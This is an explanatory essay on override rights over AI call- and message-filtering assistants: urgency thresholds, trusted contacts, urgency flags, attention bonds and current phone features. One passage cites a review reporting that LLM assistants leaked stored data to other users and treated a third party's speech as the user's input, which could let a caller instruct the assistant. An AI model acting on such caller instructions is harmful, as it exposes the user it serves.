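# Override rights over a personal AI assistant: default settings, emergency channels and trusted contacts

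## What a message-filtering assistant decides, and what an override changes

A filtering assistant is software that decides whether to deliver an incoming call or message to its user immediately, deliver it later, summarize it, or reply or hang up without telling the user. Email spam filters have done a simple version of this for decades. Newer phones can also answer a call from an unknown number, ask why the person is calling, and ring or hang up depending on the answer. The user is the recipient, and anyone who calls or writes to them is a sender. An override is an instruction or signal that replaces the assistant's decision with another, usually immediate delivery. Designers have to decide who should be able to give an override, what signal they should use, and what should happen when the recipient has never changed the settings.

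### A call at three in the morning

Suppose a patient on the waiting list for a kidney is asleep with his phone beside him, and an assistant answers calls from unknown numbers. The hospital finds a match and calls from a withheld number. The assistant asks who is calling and why, takes a message from the transplant coordinator and saves it for the morning, by which time the hospital has offered the kidney to someone else.

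The patient is invented, but the hospital's actions follow published instructions. The Royal Free Hospital in London tells patients waiting for a kidney to keep their phones on and answer every call, "especially blocked telephone numbers". The average wait in the UK is three years. Staff try every number the patient has given them, including landlines, and if nobody answers, the kidney goes to another patient. In the United States, Transplant Living's *Receiving "the call"* also advises patients to answer day and night. This advice relies on a switched-on phone ringing, which a filtering assistant may prevent.

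Hospitals have noticed the problem in more routine business too. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center warns iPhone users that Apple's iOS 26 software may move its calls and texts into folders for unknown senders or spam, and it lists nine numbers for patients to save. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *How to Prevent Missed Calls on Your Smartphone* explains similar settings to patients. These warnings show that the hospitals are worried, but they don't measure how often patients miss calls.

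People also make this mistake without any assistant. Consumer Reports quotes Adam Cheriff, chief of clinical operations at Weill Cornell Medicine, who says that his staff "call and call and call" patients who don't pick up, sometimes because they take the unfamiliar number for a robocall. According to EMARKETER's *Spam concerns are making it harder for providers to reach patients*, 66% of adults admit to having ignored an important call for that reason, though this figure is rough because it is self-reported and comes from a market-research firm. An assistant should therefore be compared with a drowsy person looking at "No Caller ID". An assistant that asks why the coordinator is calling, then rings and shows the answer on the screen, could well do better than that person. The one in the example did worse because it took the message and let him sleep.

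### Five decisions, two errors

The assistant had five options when the call came in.

| Decision | What the coordinator gets | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | A ringing phone | The call, at once |
| Hold | Voicemail, or silence | The message, later |
| Summarise | A chance to leave a message | A shortened version, which may omit the word that mattered |
| Answer | A conversation with software | A transcript, or possibly nothing |
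| Refuse | A dead line | Perhaps an entry in a list |

Real products combine these actions in sequence. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* describes how the assistant on a Pixel phone answers, asks who is calling and why, and hangs up if it classes the call as spam. Otherwise, it rings the phone and shows the caller's reply. MacRumors' *Get Your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer* describes an equivalent iPhone setting, which keeps the caller on hold while a transcript appears on the recipient's screen. In the hospital case, the patient would have received his kidney offer if the assistant had delivered the message after answering, instead of holding it.

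When an assistant answers calls, the user can also miss one without noticing. Samsung tells customers that they may find missed calls in their call list even though no call seemed to arrive, because the AI may have answered an unregistered number and the caller hung up, with no missed-call notification. A transplant coordinator with a donor kidney in cold storage and a list of patients might easily hang up too.

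These decisions can go wrong in two ways. A message is wrongly held if the recipient would have wanted it at once but did not get it in time, and wrongly delivered if it interrupted the recipient without good reason. These definitions depend only on the outcome, so the kidney offer counts as wrongly held even though the assistant was polite to the hospital. They also avoid confusion, because engineers use opposite names for what is the same event to the recipient. Engineers who build spam filters call a lost good email a false positive, because the filter looks for spam, while engineers who build urgency detectors call a missed urgent message a false negative, because the detector looks for urgency.

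Most people who have thought about the two errors treat them as unequal. *PersoNo* (2025) presents a system that uses a large language model to classify how urgent notifications are for someone wearing a mixed-reality headset. It prioritizes missing as few urgent notifications as possible, because people in earlier studies tolerated interruptions in order not to miss important updates. That assumption is about notifications in general, and it may not hold for someone who gets forty sales calls a week.

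Better information reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate either. In the *PersoNo* tests, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen urgent notification above a randomly chosen non-urgent one 70.8% of the time, and 78.6% of the time when it was also given the wearer's activity. Guessing would get 50%.

### Rules, estimates and defaults

An assistant can decide by its own estimate, as in *PersoNo*, or by an explicit rule the recipient set, such as "always let my sister through". When the two conflict, the rule normally wins, so it is in effect an override that the recipient gives in advance. Apple's *Set up a Focus on Mac* describes a mode in which software picks out the important notifications, but whatever the user has specifically allowed or silenced stays allowed or silenced.

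A default is the setting that applies if the recipient changes nothing. If the patient's phone came with screening switched on, the assistant held his kidney offer under a policy he never chose and may not have known about. If he switched screening on himself because of robocalls, he made a choice, but he probably wasn't thinking about calls from transplant coordinators.

Explicit rules are also limited because they need something to match. The patient can save Ohio State's nine numbers because the hospital publishes them, but he can't save a withheld number. Even a rule for a saved number is imprecise, since Ohio State sends appointment reminders, bills and other care-related texts from the same number. His only reliable rule for not missing the kidney offer is to let every unknown caller ring, which brings back all the calls he wanted the assistant to stop.

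Under a confirmation model, an assistant acts only after the user approves. Under an objection model, it acts unless the user objects. Neither is much use for deciding whether to wake the user at three in the morning, because asking for approval would wake the user anyway and a sleeping user can't object.

### Who can hold an override

The recipient is the obvious person to hold the override right, but in the hospital case he is badly placed to use it. He can set a rule beforehand, though withheld numbers make this difficult. During the call, he could read the transcript and pick up if he were awake. Afterwards, he can only read the message.

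A named contact is someone to whom the recipient has given an override right. Transplant units already use a similar arrangement. The Royal Free Hospital asks for details of anyone else the patient wants it to contact, and the National Kidney Federation, a British charity, tells patients to leave a number for their next of kin. In Singapore, according to SGH Transplantpedia's *What If I missed a call?*, staff try both the patient and the next of kin before moving to the next suitable patient. If the hospital reaches a patient's sister and she is a named contact, her call will make his phone ring, and she can pass on the message even though his assistant is still holding the hospital's call. This works only if her own phone rings for an unknown number, which it won't if she has the same assistant with the same settings.

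The right could instead go to any sender who declares that a call or message cannot wait. This declaration, an urgency flag, has no effect until a rule or default gives it one, and products can separate the flag from its effect. 9to5Google's *Google Phone beta rolling out ‘urgent’ Expressive Calling* describes a test version of Google's phone app in which the general feature is on by default, but a separate setting determines whether an urgent call may interrupt Do Not Disturb. In *New Android features keep you focused on what matters most*, Ghosh (2025) introduced urgent calls as a feature for friends. Android Authority's *Google’s new ‘Call Reason’ feature* (2025) reported that the flag worked only between saved contacts at launch. This restriction keeps strangers from abusing the flag, but it also excludes strangers with urgent calls, such as a transplant coordinator whose number is withheld.

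The last possible holder is a public authority or the company that provides the software, which can build in an exception that the recipient never set. According to Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone*, call screening turns off for 24 hours after someone calls the emergency services. Apple gives no reason there, but a likely one is that a dispatcher or paramedic may need to call back from an unfamiliar number. A provider could also keep its own list of trusted institutions. In *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction*, Pandit, Sarker and colleagues (2023) designed an assistant whose list of callers who always get through can include schools and hospitals as well as the user's contacts. Without such a list, or a law that requires one, the phone treats a hospital like any other unknown sender.

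### How far an override reaches

The override described so far only makes the phone ring. A wider right would let the holder demand a reply from the recipient himself, with the assistant alerting him until he responds. A still wider right would let the holder see information, such as the recipient's location. The widest would let the holder change the recipient's settings or make the assistant act on his behalf.

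The argument for letting someone's call wake the user at night does not justify giving that person other override rights, so these rights are not simply degrees of trust.

An override that only makes the phone ring leaves the next decision to the recipient, who can judge whether the call is genuine and hang up. If the caller lied about the urgency, the recipient loses some sleep. If the override requires a reply, he can no longer ignore the call, and the sender learns that he is there and awake. If the assistant gives out his location, a stranger who lied can learn where he sleeps, and the recipient cannot take that information back. If a caller can change settings, the effects outlast the call, and the recipient may not find out for weeks.

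Another reason to wake the patient is that the decision is his. At the Royal Free Hospital, once the transplant team thinks a kidney is suitable, it tells the patient about the donor to help him decide whether to accept. If an assistant accepted the offer for him because the caller had said it was urgent, it would be making the choice he needed to be awake for.

A serious objection is that ringing is sometimes useless. If the patient has collapsed at home, his sister can make the phone ring all night, but she needs his location. He therefore has good reason to grant her access to it explicitly and in advance, but this doesn't justify treating that access as part of "always let my sister through". Hospital records systems handle a similar need with break-the-glass access, which lets a user bypass normal permissions in an emergency and records the reason for later review. Wider rights also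 don't always include narrower ones. A man may be content for his employer to see his location on a working day but not want the employer to wake him.

The separation is harder to maintain in software than to describe. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that are based on large language models and serve one person but come to involve others. They describe assistants that exposed stored data to other users or treated a third party's speech as the main user's input. They attribute part of the problem to the standard chat format, which typically has a single "user" role for all human input. In a call-screening assistant built that way, a caller who should at most be able to make the phone ring could end up giving the assistant instructions. The review cannot show how often this happens because it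 excluded studies that did not document a risk, and it covers assistants in general rather than call filters.

### Errors that nobody sees

Recipients notice a wrongly delivered message because the phone has just woken them, and they can then block the number or tighten a rule. But if they never see a wrongly held message, they cannot tell the assistant that it made a mistake, and it keeps making the same decision.

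Machine-learning researchers call this one-sided feedback. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives the example of a spam filter whose user never opens the spam folder, and reports that the missing corrections can severely impair simple methods that learn from each mistake. The paper also shows that other methods work better, including some that choose which cases to ask about. A filtering assistant could similarly show the recipient a few held messages each week, including some it was confident it should hold.

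Users who rarely check their spam may have a precise filter, or they may be losing important mail without knowing it. *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google's account of its email filtering, treats the fact that users rarely felt the need to check as evidence that the filter was precise. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports that 52% of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer-security website said they regularly checked, and only 12% said they never did. The poll is old and its respondents were hardly typical email users, so it doesn't refute Google, but it does show that checking habits vary a good deal, which makes them a poor measure of a filter's accuracy.

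The comparison with email also fails when a message is urgent. A good email is usually still useful when its owner finds it in the spam folder. By the time the patient checks his held calls at eight o'clock, the kidney is no longer available, and he can only fix the rule for next time. For calls like this one, an override has to work while the recipient is asleep, so he must set it up beforehand or someone else must be able to use it.

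### How little direct research there is

Little research directly addresses who should be able to override a personal filtering assistant. The nearest experiment, by Pandit and colleagues, tests whether an assistant can tell humans from recordings by asking unknown callers two to five everyday questions. The assistant blocked 95% of 144 simulated mass robocalls, and 80% of the people who tried it could answer its questions without difficulty. But all 40 participants played callers, so the experiment did not cover recipients who missed something or anyone who held an override. The assistant also does not assess urgency, so a transplant coordinator and a live telemarketer both get through because both are human.

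Experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, are more relevant to the question of rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied participants over one simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others let the assistant do whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when unsure, and a third group wrote standing rules beforehand. The same three arrangements are available for filtering calls. However, the participants were awake and supervising throughout, and the experiment tested what an assistant does on the user's behalf, not which callers it lets through.

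## The theory of when an exception is worth having

Computer scientists and economists were working on this problem before smartphones existed, mostly because of email. They accept that an assistant will sometimes make each of the two errors, and ask which choice harms the recipient less on average.

### One rule for every message

Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, H the cost to the recipient of holding an urgent message, and I the cost of interrupting him for nothing. If the assistant delivers the message, it makes a mistake only when the message isn't urgent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)I. If it holds the message, it makes a mistake only when the message is urgent, so the expected cost is pH. It should therefore deliver when

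pH > (1 − p)I

which is the same as p > I/(H + I).

Suppose that holding an urgent message is 200 times as bad as a needless interruption, so H = 200 and I = 1. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the assistant should ring the phone even for a call it thinks is 99% likely not to be urgent.

This is less permissive than it sounds, because urgent calls from strangers are rare. If someone gets forty sales calls a week and one urgent call a year from unknown numbers, about one in 2,000 of those calls is urgent. That is 0.05%, a tenth of the threshold, so the assistant should hold an unknown call unless it learns more, which is a reason to ask callers why they are ringing.

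*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) sets out the fuller model behind this rule. The three, all at Microsoft, presented the paper in 1999, and 2013 is the date of the online edition. The harm done by an interruption depends on what the recipient is doing, which the software infers from his calendar, his typing and the noise in his office. The harm done by holding a message grows with each minute that he hasn't read it. The model compares alerting him now with leaving him alone until he would have checked his email anyway.

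In an invented example, a message has a 10% chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay does 6 units of harm if it is urgent and 0.1 units if it isn't, for an average of 0.69. If the recipient won't check his inbox for another 20 minutes, an alert now prevents 13.8 units of harm on average. He is equally likely to be in a meeting, where an interruption does 20 units of harm, or browsing the web, where it does 2. An interruption therefore does 11 units of harm on average, so the software should send the alert. If he was going to check in 10 minutes, the alert would prevent only 6.9 units, and the software should not interrupt him. By the same reasoning, an alert is most useful to someone who won't check for hours, like the sleeping transplant patient.

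Horvitz and colleagues also count the harm of the interruption when the message turns out to be urgent, which changes the simple rule to pH > I. When H is 200 times I, this raises the threshold only from 0.498% to 0.5%. The change matters more for minor business. If holding an urgent message is only twice as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

Their model also covers summaries. One alert about five messages interrupts the recipient once, so it can be worth sending even if none of the five would justify an alert alone. They note that a longer alert is more distracting, and that adding up the value of each message overstates the total when several are about the same thing.

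All of this depends on a decent estimate of urgency. In a test of the software, one of the three researchers scored 200 emails that had arrived over three days, and the software's scores correlated with the researcher's at 0.9. This is a strong result, but the test was very small and the researcher had helped design the software.

### Holding a message for a limited time

Bounded deferral is a compromise between delivering a message now and leaving it for later. If the recipient is busy when a message arrives, the assistant delivers it when he becomes free or after a set time, whichever comes first.

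*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) measured how long 113 Microsoft employees stayed busy. The participants had written their own rules for what counted as busy, based on which programs they were using and whether anyone was talking near the computer. Over three working days the researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

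They then compared one week's email for two employees with the times when each was busy. With a four-minute limit, the alerts that would have interrupted them while busy fell from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers counted every wait from the start of a busy spell. They later built a control panel that let users set separate limits for low, medium and high urgency and see a forecast of how many interruptions each setting would cause.

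Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the limit should be. Let f(t) be what the recipient loses by seeing a message after a delay of t, c the cost of interrupting him while he is busy, and g(t) the probability that he is still busy at time t. If the limit is t, the expected cost is

W(t) = (c + f(t))g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s)(−g′(s)) ds

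The first term covers the case in which he is still busy at the limit and suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers the cases in which he becomes free earlier and suffers only the delay.

The formula becomes simpler if busy spells end at a constant rate, λ. Waiting a little longer then lowers the expected loss as long as f′(t) < λc, that is, as long as the loss from another minute's delay is less than the harm of an interruption multiplied by the chance that the recipient becomes free in that minute. So a message that loses value steadily doesn't need a time limit, because the assistant should either deliver it at once or wait until the recipient is free. A limit helps when the loss is small at first and then jumps, as when a hospital stops trying to reach one patient and calls the next. Even then, the assistant has to check that interrupting the recipient before the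 jump is better than waiting until he is free.

The office results do not carry over to the night. With an average busy spell of 43 seconds, λ is about 1.4 a minute. If an interruption does 1 unit of harm, the assistant should hold any message whose delay does less than 1.4 units of harm a minute. If a sleeping man will wake in four hours on average, and waking him early does 20 units of harm, the threshold λc is 20/240, or about 0.08 units a minute. The assistant should therefore wake him for some messages that it would hold at the office, even though waking him does twenty times as much harm, because he would otherwise see them much later. These numbers are rough, since a constant rate of waking describes sleep poorly.

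Calls are harder to defer than messages because a caller has to stay on the line, whereas a text can wait four minutes without its sender noticing.

### Five contacts, then twenty

An override right is a standing permission, so the recipient has to judge it over a year or more of use. The following example is invented, and one unit is the harm done by one needless interruption.

A man gives five people the right to make his phone ring whatever his assistant decides. Each makes 0.6 emergency calls a year, and the assistant would wrongly hold 10% of them. Holding an emergency call does him 500 units of harm. The five also use the override 60 times a year for things that could have waited. The override adds a 3% chance each year that a fraudster posing as one of them gets through and does him 2,000 units of harm.

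He then considers adding fifteen friends and colleagues, who have 0.05 emergencies a year each and would each use the override needlessly four times.

| Per year | First five | Fifteen more |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 3 | 0.75 |
| Emergencies wrongly held without an override | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Units saved by the override | 150 | 37.5 |
| Cost of needless uses | 60 | 60 |
| Expected cost of fraud | 60 | not yet counted |
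| Net result | +30 | −22.5 |

The first five are worth having, though not by much. The gain would disappear if the yearly chance of fraud were 4.5% instead of 3%. It would also disappear if the assistant made fewer mistakes, because the override protects against those mistakes. If the assistant wrongly held only 5% of emergencies, the override would save the man 75 units but leave him 45 units worse off overall.

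The other fifteen people leave him worse off even before he considers fraud. He could easily miss this by looking at the list as a whole, because all twenty together still bring a gain of 7.5 units if the risk of fraud stays at 3%. But the risk will probably rise, and if each new name adds as much as each of the first five did, the expected loss from fraud grows by another 180 units.

He should therefore consider each person separately. One of the fifteen saves him 2.5 units a year, so giving that person the override is still worthwhile if they use it needlessly twice a year, but not three times. He may be right to include a brother who rarely calls, even if the brother has few emergencies, and to leave out a close friend who thinks everything is an emergency.

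### What an urgency flag tells the assistant

A named contact's override works because the recipient chose that person. Anyone can send an urgency flag, so its value depends on who else uses it.

Under the basic rule, the assistant should deliver when the odds of urgency are better than I to H, which is 1 to 200 in the first example. A flag multiplies the odds of urgency by the share of urgent callers who use it, divided by the share of other callers who use it.

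For the man who gets forty sales calls a week, the odds that an unknown caller is urgent are about 1 to 2,000. Suppose that 90% of urgent callers use the flag and only 3% of the others do. A flag then multiplies the odds by 30, to 30 to 2,000, and his phone should ring. If 9% of the others use the flag, it multiplies the odds by only 10, which puts them right at the threshold. If everyone flags every call, a flag doesn't change the odds.

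An urgency flag that senders can set without penalty tends to be misused, because a salesman gains by making the phone ring and loses nothing by lying. The 1999 email software used the sender's priority flag as only one of many clues, along with who the sender was, how many people the message went to, and whether it contained phrases like "right away".

Placing a burden on the sender restores some of the flag's meaning if it deters people with trivial business more than people with urgent business. If callers have to ring twice, a frightened sister will redial and someone with a minor question probably won't, but an autodialler can redial thousands of numbers for almost nothing. A record of past flags places no burden on honest senders and lets recipients ignore people who have lied before. It works among people who know each other, as with Google's Call Reason, but does little about a stranger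 who will never call again. A refundable payment could work on strangers too.

### Attention bonds

The simplest payment is postage. A piece for the Cato Institute suggested that senders attach as much postage as they like to an email and that the recipient keep it. The amount would appear on the recipient's screen to show how much the message mattered. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) summarises an experiment on email postage by Robert Kraut and colleagues. Senders who had to pay chose their recipients more carefully and sent fewer messages. The experiment did not support using postage to show a message's importance, because recipients did not see it as a sign of value.

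Loder and colleagues propose an attention bond, which an honest sender can expect to get back. The recipient sets an amount, and a stranger who wants to reach him must put it in escrow with a third party, or the system destroys the message. After reading the message, the recipient alone decides whether to keep the money or release it. People he already knows are on a list and pay nothing, and he can add the stranger to it. An earlier version, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004), specifies that the sender gets the money back after a while if the recipient does nothing.

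A sender knows what is in a message before anyone opens it, while a filter can only estimate. A bond, which the recipient can keep, makes senders act on what they know. Suppose every unknown caller posts a $2 bond, and recipients keep it from 90% of telemarketers and 5% of other strangers. On average, a telemarketer then loses $1.80 per call and another stranger loses 10 cents.

A flat charge on every message cannot make this distinction. Friends and strangers pay the same, and an honest sender never gets the money back. Some messages the recipient would have liked are never sent, because they weren't worth the charge to the sender.

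Loder and colleagues also find that the bond can do better than a perfect filter, which costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Say a message is worth 5 units to its sender and costs the recipient 1 unit to read. A perfect filter blocks it. If the recipient instead reads it and keeps a bond of 2, the sender gains 3 units and the recipient gains 1. The bond works best when most messages from strangers are unwelcome and their senders have a lot to gain. They concede in the 2004 paper that a bond can do harm when most messages are welcome.

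One weakness is that recipients would set the bond too high. In the simplest version of the model, the best bond overall equals the recipient's average loss from reading a stranger's message. The recipient does better by setting it halfway between that loss and the largest gain any sender could make. If he loses 2 units on the average message and the largest gain is 10, he'll ask for 6 when 2 would be best overall. Senders who would gain between 2 and 6 units then don't send their messages.

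The recipient might also keep the money from people whose messages he was glad to get. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why he might not. Returning a bond shows a stranger that he wants to hear more, and a reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who would otherwise not take the risk. Senders with limited time can write to people who ask for less. Two people who expect to keep writing to each other also save trouble by dropping the bonds. Loder and colleagues also mention a blunter remedy, giving forfeited bonds to charity. *SPAM* (2011), an overview of anti-spam methods, describes a similar scheme in which a non-profit organisation receives the complaint fee.

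The kidney offer fits this system badly, because it matters far more to the patient than to the hospital, which has other patients to call. The 2004 paper warns that bonds discourage messages that matter a lot to the recipient and little to the sender, and that organisations which depend on incoming tips or enquiries may not want them. The 2006 paper suggests a negative bond for such cases, in which the recipient offers to pay the sender. But a two-dollar payment wouldn't solve the coordinator's problem, which is getting the patient's phone to ring.

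### Senders who cannot pay

John Levine raised the problem of poor senders in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice. A bond of a couple of dollars is no trouble for most Americans, but he wrote that it would be a large part of a week's disposable income for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, and that a person without a bank account probably couldn't post it anyway.

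Panic causes a similar problem for people with money. Suppose a passer-by finds the recipient's mother collapsed in the street and uses her own phone to call him. The passer-by has no escrow account and no time to open one, so a bond would block one of the calls that matter most.

In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Marshall Van Alstyne, who supports bonds, suggested a two-cent bond that the sender could reuse if the recipient didn't claim it. Earlier contacts might be exempt. He admitted that this would constrain speech, but argued that people can't get attention for a free message when most email is spam. Such a small bond largely resolves the objection about income, but it doesn't help someone without an account.

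The 2004 paper also suggests that the recipient's system could ask for a smaller bond from senders who are likely to be relatives. For example, one author had family members with AOL addresses, which few spammers used. The paper also proposes "letters of reference". If a trusted contact copies a third person into an email, that person can write to the recipient for a while without a bond. This is close to what the transplant patient needs. If the hospital reaches his sister first, she could give its number a temporary pass, but the passer-by still has nobody to vouch for her.

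Van Alstyne has since worked on a way to charge people afterwards. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, is about online advertising. It rejects the idea that people harmed by adverts should bid against the advertisers, partly because poorer people would be at a disadvantage. It also points out that you have to give a message your attention to find out that it wasn't worth it, and you can't get that attention back. It proposes auditing some advertisers and penalising those whose adverts do harm.

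The same method could apply to urgency flags, although Parker and colleagues do not discuss them. Anyone could flag a call for free, and the phone company would check one flag in ten. A fine of 10 units for each false flag it caught would cost a liar as much on average as a charge of 1 unit per flag, and an honest caller would pay nothing. The company would need to know who the caller was and be able to collect the fine, so the method would not work against many fraudsters.

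Levine's objection therefore stands for emergencies. A recipient could still ask ordinary strangers for a bond, but he would also need a free way for urgent calls to get through.

### Unknown costs and callers who adapt

Nobody knows the right values of H and I. Researchers have tried asking people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. Achloptas and Horvitz describe a study in which two office workers watched videos of themselves and labelled each stretch by how costly an interruption would have been. The answers don't transfer well from one person to another. The literature survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) cites a study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work and others found them very disruptive.

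H is harder still to estimate, since few people can say how bad it would be to miss a call about a donor kidney. But the rule depends only on the ratio of H to I, so a designer could ask how many needless wakings someone would accept to avoid missing one such call. A ratio of 50 gives a threshold of about 2%, and a ratio of 2,000 gives 0.05%.

Experience won't correct a bad guess quickly. In the example with five contacts, the assistant would wrongly hold back an emergency about once every three years, and the fraud would happen about once every 33 years. The man would notice the 60 needless calls every year and might well cancel an override that was worth keeping.

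The model also assumes that callers behave the same way whatever the rule is. Loder and colleagues cite reports from internet providers that spammers responded to filter changes in as little as two hours. If an assistant gives weight to the words "right away", salesmen will use them in their messages. Honest people adapt too, and a friend who finds that the override always works may start using it for dinner plans.

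Bonds would give criminals new opportunities. Levine expected fake payments from fake banks, and scams that trick people into sending messages so that the recipient can keep their bonds. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, argues that hijacked computers may make bonds unworkable. A criminal who controls someone else's computer could perhaps post bonds with the owner's money.

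Even an honest payment system would stop bulk callers more easily than a fraudster who has picked his victim. Someone who sends a million messages can't afford to lose two cents on each. A fraudster with a 1% chance of taking 2,000 units from the man in the example expects to make 20 units from the call, so he would risk a bond of 2. Learning which five names always make the phone ring would also help the fraudster, so the 3% risk of fraud depends partly on how well the man keeps that list secret.

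## How phones and AI assistants let people through today

The man with five trusted names could set up most of his list on a phone he already owns. Apple and Google both offer several ways to reach someone whose phone is silenced, and OpenAI has added a feature to ChatGPT that can alert a friend when a user seems to be in danger. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own instructions, which describe the features but not how well they work. Journalists who tried the features used only one or two phones, so they can confirm little more than that the settings exist.

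### People the recipient has chosen

On Apple's devices, a Focus is a mode, such as Do Not Disturb, that silences notifications while the user works, sleeps or does something else he doesn't want interrupted. In each Focus, the user can either name the people who may still reach him or name the people to silence and let everyone else through. On a Mac, he can separately choose whether to allow phone calls from everybody, only the allowed people, anyone in his address book or a short list of favourites. An allowed person calls as usual, and the user's device alerts him as usual.

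These permissions are set separately for each Focus, so a sister who can reach the user during Work may not be able to reach him during Sleep unless he adds her there too. A Focus can also start on a schedule, at a particular place or when he opens an app. On a Mac, the Gaming Focus starts by default whenever he connects a game controller, and Apple warns users to specify people or apps if they want notifications while it is on. Someone who connects a controller and has never opened the settings may silence his whole family without having chosen to.

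Emergency Bypass is set for each contact rather than for each Focus. According to the iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the user opens a person's entry in Contacts, edits the ringtone or text tone, and turns on the bypass. That person can then make the phone sound even when it is silenced or a Focus is on. Calls and texts have separate switches, so the user can allow one without the other. iPhone Life's *Use Emergency Bypass on iPhone to Sidestep Focus Modes* found that the feature still worked on iOS 26.

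Apple also lets her through if he names her as an emergency contact in his Medical ID, a health profile stored on the phone. People may fill that in for paramedics, without thinking about who should be able to wake them.

An allowed person or a contact with Emergency Bypass doesn't have to accept the role, and Apple's steps don't include telling them about it. Secrecy gives some protection against fraud, but a sister who doesn't know her call would get through may assume her brother's phone is silent at night and not call.

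### Calling twice

A passer-by who finds the recipient's mother in the street isn't on any of these lists, but can get through by calling again if the recipient has allowed repeated calls. Apple's setting lets through anyone who calls two or more times within three minutes. Android has a similar setting with a 15-minute limit.

The difference could matter to the kidney patient. If the coordinator tries his mobile, then his landline, then his sister, and tries the mobile again after five minutes, the second call to the mobile would ring on an Android phone but stay silent on an iPhone. Android's longer limit also lets through more repeat calls that aren't urgent, such as those from a dentist's receptionist who calls at 10:00 and again at 10:12. Both rules may fail if the caller's number is withheld, because the phone may be unable to match the two calls.

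The recipient turns this exception on or off for all callers at once, so he can't deny it to autodiallers without also denying it to passers-by.

### Letting the sender decide

Someone who redials may not know that the phone treats the second call differently. Two other features prompt the sender to say whether a message can wait.

Someone who texts an iPhone user with a Focus on may see a notice that the user has silenced notifications, along with a Notify Anyway button. Tapping it sends the notification through despite the Focus, according to iPhone Life's *How to Turn Off Notify Anyway on iPhone & iPad*, which tested the feature on iOS 26.4. The sender therefore decides for each message whether to override the Focus.

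The recipient makes this possible by sharing his Focus status, which Apple presents as a way to let people know he is busy. They can see that he has silenced notifications, but not which Focus he is using. A man who only wants his colleagues to know that he's asleep may also give them a button for waking him. He can stop sharing his status entirely, for one Focus, or with one person.

In *Why does 'Notify Anyway' button appear for contacts in Do Not Disturb* (2026), a thread on Apple's support forum, a user asked why the button appeared to someone already on the allowed list. Another user answered that it depends only on whether the recipient shares his status, so anyone who writes to him may see it. According to Apple's iOS 16 instructions, however, the status appears to people outside the allowed list. One thread isn't enough to establish whether Apple has changed this. If the answer is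 right, some allowed senders see a warning that their message won't interrupt the recipient, even though it will.

Google's equivalent for calls, Call Reason, is part of Expressive Calling and lets a caller mark a call as urgent before the other person picks up. 9to5Google reports that the recipient sees "It's urgent!" with an animated siren, and that the label stays in his call history if he misses the call. Android Authority's *Google starts testing Android's new DND-overriding call option* (2025) points out that these calls get past Do Not Disturb only if he separately allows it, so he can see the labels without letting every contact wake him. Another advantage, according to Android Central's *Android phones are finally getting a way to flag 'urgent' calls*, is that he no longer has to put people on a permanent list in case of an emergency.

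The limit to saved contacts may be weaker than it sounds. Ghosh, who manages Android products at Google, describes flagging a call "to a saved contact", meaning one in the caller's address book. If the phone checks only that address book, a scammer could get around the limit by saving the victim as a contact.

Google announced Call Reason on 2 December 2025, and testers were getting it by 12 December. The caller and the recipient both needed the beta version of Google's phone app then. GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2026) describes a broader design with four labels, "catch up", "news to share", "quick question" and "urgent call", which the caller's phone sends by text message. It treats the whole feature as unreleased, which doesn't fit the December test. It may rely on an earlier look at the app's code. None of these accounts describes a release beyond the beta.

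GoogleWatchBlog also predicts that people with friends who like to joke will find every call marked urgent. 9to5Google describes a single switch that lets urgent calls through during Do Not Disturb, so someone with one such friend might have to either put up with that friend's calls or silence everyone's urgent calls.

Apps can also mark notifications as urgent. Apple calls these Time Sensitive Notifications, and Calendar is one app that sends them. On a Mac, the recipient has to allow them both for the app and for the Focus.

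### When the software judges importance

Unlike these features, Apple's Intelligent Breakthrough and Silencing requires the phone to estimate whether a message matters. When the recipient turns it on for a Focus, Apple's AI lets through notifications it classes as important and silences those it classes as unimportant. The recipient can leave it off in most Focuses, but it is always on in the Reduce Interruptions Focus. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model, and Apple doesn't offer it in every language.

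In the iOS 27 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the recipient's explicit choices still always override the AI's estimate. The phone therefore has to check first whether the recipient has set a rule for the notification. If so, the phone follows that rule, however confident the AI is that the recipient was wrong. It uses the AI's estimate only when there is no rule.

Suppose a user has allowed alerts from his sister and silenced his brother after a quarrel. At two in the morning the phone alerts him to a picture of his sister's cat, and an hour later it stays silent when his brother writes that their mother is in hospital. This happens even if the AI is 99% sure that the picture can wait and just as sure that he would want to know about his mother.

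Apple could have let a confident estimate that a message is important override a silence rule, so that a user who had silenced his brother would still be alerted to his text about their mother. But then the user could no longer rely on silencing anyone, and the people he had silenced would have a reason to make their messages sound important. He can reduce the risk of missing urgent news by allowing calls from silenced people, an option described in Apple's iOS 16 documentation. His brother could then ring, though his texts would still arrive without a sound.

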